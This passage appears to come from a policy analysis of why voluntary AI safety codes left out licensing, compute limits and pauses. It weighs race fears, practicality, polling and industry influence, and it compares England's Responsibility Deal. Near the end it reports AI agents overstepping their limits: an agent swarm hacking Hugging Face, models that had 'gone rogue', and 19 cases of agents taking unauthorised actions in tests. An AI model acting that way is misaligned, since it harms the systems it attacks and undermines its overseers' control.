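Governments may have left the options out because they feared losing a technological race. Evidence for this would be officials citing foreign rivals when they rejected an option, and governments with no lead to protect going further than the United States.

When people ask why his government has not set limits on AI, Trump often warns that American companies will fall behind Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

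The evidence fits the second prediction less well. None of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a frontier developer, and most of them still rely on guidance and strategies. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, which fits the prediction, but they are exceptions. A government without a frontier developer may instead fear losing investment or access to the best models. Schwab and colleagues note that much AI policy in these jurisdictions aims to secure a share of the benefits.

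The race argument also explains some omissions better than others. A country that worried only about speed would have more reason to reject a pause than to reject liability, because a pause would delay even careful American companies, while liability costs a company little if its models do no harm.

The public is less worried about the AI race with China than Trump is. In a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Officials might reasonably give China more weight than voters do, because they see intelligence that voters don't.

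This fear is hard to treat as a complete alternative to industry influence, because companies have encouraged it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed counted claims about an arms race as one way companies set the agenda. A historian would need to know whether officials held this view before company executives argued for it, and whether they would have held it anyway.

### The impractical and the merely untried

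If officials dropped options for being impractical, they should have kept the easiest ones longest. Courts already handle liability claims, and aviation authorities already license companies and approve aircraft. China requires approval for public AI services. In June 2026, Washington kept two models offline for almost three weeks.

A worldwide compute ceiling is far harder to enforce than a domestic licence. Ansari found that controls on models in use fail against a highly capable state. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but a smaller one for a domestic licence, because most developers would cooperate to stay in business.

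The codes still omit licensing as completely as they omit compute limits. So impracticality can explain the lack of compute limits, and perhaps of an open-ended pause, but it doesn't explain the lack of licensing well.

Officials could answer that models are hard to judge. A licence is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and Westover doubts that anyone can yet show that a dangerous model is safe. This is a good reason for caution, but the same doubt applies to the tests that developers run on their own models, which all six codes require.

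### What people wanted

Low support for these options in surveys would suggest that politicians left them out because voters had no interest in them. Four American polls from 2026 give an idea of the support, and are reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Reuters article on voters, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

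| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Should review be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October | 3,526 registered voters | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans do |
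| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | 2,545 adults | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Two-thirds say no |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels. But it paired most options with the strongest objection to them, and support for oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight wordings. The other three pollsters reached similar conclusions by different methods, so the support is probably real.

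It is less certain which specific measures people support. None of the four questions mentions licences, and someone who wants stricter regulation may never have thought about them. The most relevant finding, from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI. That preference is closer to independent approval than to anything in the codes, though it would also fit an outside audit with no power to stop a release.

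Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. When Quinnipiac let people choose between pausing and slowing down, 30% chose a pause and 47% chose to slow down, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Campaigners can use this result to report that 77% want AI to slow down or stop, and companies can use it to report that 70% did not choose a pause.

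Voters' preferences, like governments', depend partly on the options they are offered, an effect the AI Policy Institute measured directly. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters supported the ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with compulsory safeguards.

The support also predates the 2026 incidents. In July 2023, the week companies made their commitments to the White House, YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute and found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In another poll, in 2025, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

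A better version of the explanation is that voters supported regulation but didn't care enough about it to change their votes. A senator who ignored AI in 2023 had little to fear at the next election. Even in October 2026, Navigator Research found that AI ranked behind issues such as inflation, and in the ABC News poll 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle it.

Experts have been more divided than the public about the pace of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. An official who consulted AI researchers at the time would have found no majority for a pause.

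Experts agreed much more on company practice. Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements to 92 specialists for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. But the statements were about what laboratories should do, so the survey measured support for the codes' main instruments, not for those the codes omit.

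### England's pledges on food and alcohol

Researchers have studied a similar question in public health, where they had better evidence. In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which invited companies in England to sign voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges, partly because they thought the pledges were not specific or measurable.

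A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the scheme. They identified the actions behind each pledge, such as labelling bottles or cutting salt, and searched for systematic reviews of whether these actions improve health. They also looked for effective measures that the pledges left out. They read companies' plans and progress reports to judge whether the companies would have acted without the scheme.

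Cécile Knai and colleagues assessed the food pledges in *Has a Public–Private Partnership Resulted in Action on Healthier Diets in England?* (2015). Drawing on 17 evidence reviews, they concluded that some pledges could work if companies carried them out fully, but that the pledges left out the most effective strategies, such as changing prices, restricting marketing and reducing sugar. Of the actions that companies reported, 37% were clearly already under way and another 37% possibly were. The team found a similar gap in the alcohol pledges, which left out the measures best supported by evidence: making alcohol more expensive and harder to buy.

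Anthony Laverty and colleagues later estimated how the Responsibility Deal affected salt intake. Before 2011 the Food Standards Agency had set voluntary targets and monitored them closely, and men's daily intake fell by about 0.20 grams a year. Under the deal it fell by about 0.11 grams a year. They linked the slower decline to roughly 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease in England by 2017. The comparison suggests that the results of voluntary schemes depend heavily on who monitors them, although the decline may have slowed simply because companies had made the easiest reductions first.

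England came close to adopting a minimum price for alcohol, one of the missing measures. The government announced one in 2012 and dropped it in 2013, saying it lacked enough evidence. The journalist Jonathan Gornall then reported in the *BMJ* that officials had met the alcohol industry after the public consultation closed. Scotland passed its own minimum price in 2012 but enforced it only from 2018, after the industry challenged it in a long court case. Scotland therefore offers a comparison for England, as East Chicago did for Gary, because it is a similar place that adopted the measure. Gornall's report also gives some evidence of how companies gained access to the decision-making.

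The method would transfer to AI only in part. Researchers could easily check how many of the actions that AI companies report were already under way. Many probably were, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they promised to do so in Seoul. But researchers could not compare the AI codes with measures known to be effective, because nobody has comparable evidence that licensing or a compute limit prevents AI disasters. Leaving out measures that might work is easier to defend than leaving out measures known to work, as the Responsibility Deal did. The uncertainty also strengthens the case for testing the measures that the AI codes omit.

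### Why the options returned in 2026

If industry kept these options off the agenda, their return in 2026 should help explain what weakened its influence. By December, members of Congress had proposed several of them. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu wants to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophes, and two other proposals would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that some Democrats favour a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank's. None of these proposals includes a compute ceiling.

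The July incidents are the most obvious cause. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) opened its account of the Democrats' plans with models that had "gone rogue". The two proposals on hacking also closely match the incidents.

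But the change had started earlier. On 8 June, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that Democrats, under pressure from voters, were introducing more AI bills. The incidents probably sped up the change and drew attention to agents.

If events set the agenda, nobody controls it for long, because a single accident can undo years of lobbying. But companies influence which events other people hear about. Schwab and colleagues note that two developers and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts in July of agents taking unauthorised action during tests. The institute counted 19 cases in ten rounds of testing. A developer that kept such cases to itself would have more influence over the debate than one that published them. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report such incidents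 to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review.

Voters' opinions changed less than the debate did. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share was 53% in September, after the hack.

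Voters seem to have paid more attention to AI. In one exit poll from November, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But that question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. A Democrat who won on that issue has no clear mandate on licensing.

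The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, and loses much of this advantage once voters take an interest. The events of 2026 fit his argument fairly well. On this view, companies did have power over the agenda, but it depended on most people not paying attention.

The election also gave Democrats a more formal power over the agenda, because from January they will choose which bills the committees consider. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Republican-led Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions. This suggests that party control mattered as much as lobbying, unless companies had already persuaded the Republicans.

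However, the new bills draw on proposals from campaigners, not voters. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described how specialists keep proposals ready until a crisis or an election makes politicians want them. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill goes back to the 2023 open letter, and its ban on superintelligence extends the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Campaigners kept promoting these options for years but had little control over when anyone would take them up, which implies that their power to set the agenda was limited but real.

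Company leaders may have made some of the options respectable. OpenAI's call for compulsory testing in June and Amodei's September essay both came before most of the autumn's proposals. But Amodei did not endorse a power to block models until 30 November, too late to explain the options' return. Claims Journal also says the incidents prompted his promise to slow down, in which case he too was reacting to events.

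The superintelligence ban and the open-ended pause came back even though company leaders reject them, which suggests that those leaders did not decide which options could return. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that OpenAI wants to raise the limits on AI gradually as safety improves, while Sanders wants a permanent prohibition, which he intends to reintroduce in January.

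Companies may still strongly influence what can pass. Democrats will have 56 senators, but most bills need 60 votes. This favours bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports. The conflict over the other options is now visible, so researchers will be able to study it with Dahl's method of asking who wanted what and who won.

The Senate Commerce Committee may be the most revealing case. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked Warner's bill in September, and Maria Cantwell is likely to succeed him. Her framework calls for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to National Law Review. Apart from enforcement, the codes already use most of these instruments. Cantwell could have proposed licences without asking any company. She may have judged that Congress would pass audits but not licences, or she may think audits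 are better policy. Three years of codes may also have shaped what she considers a reasonable starting point.
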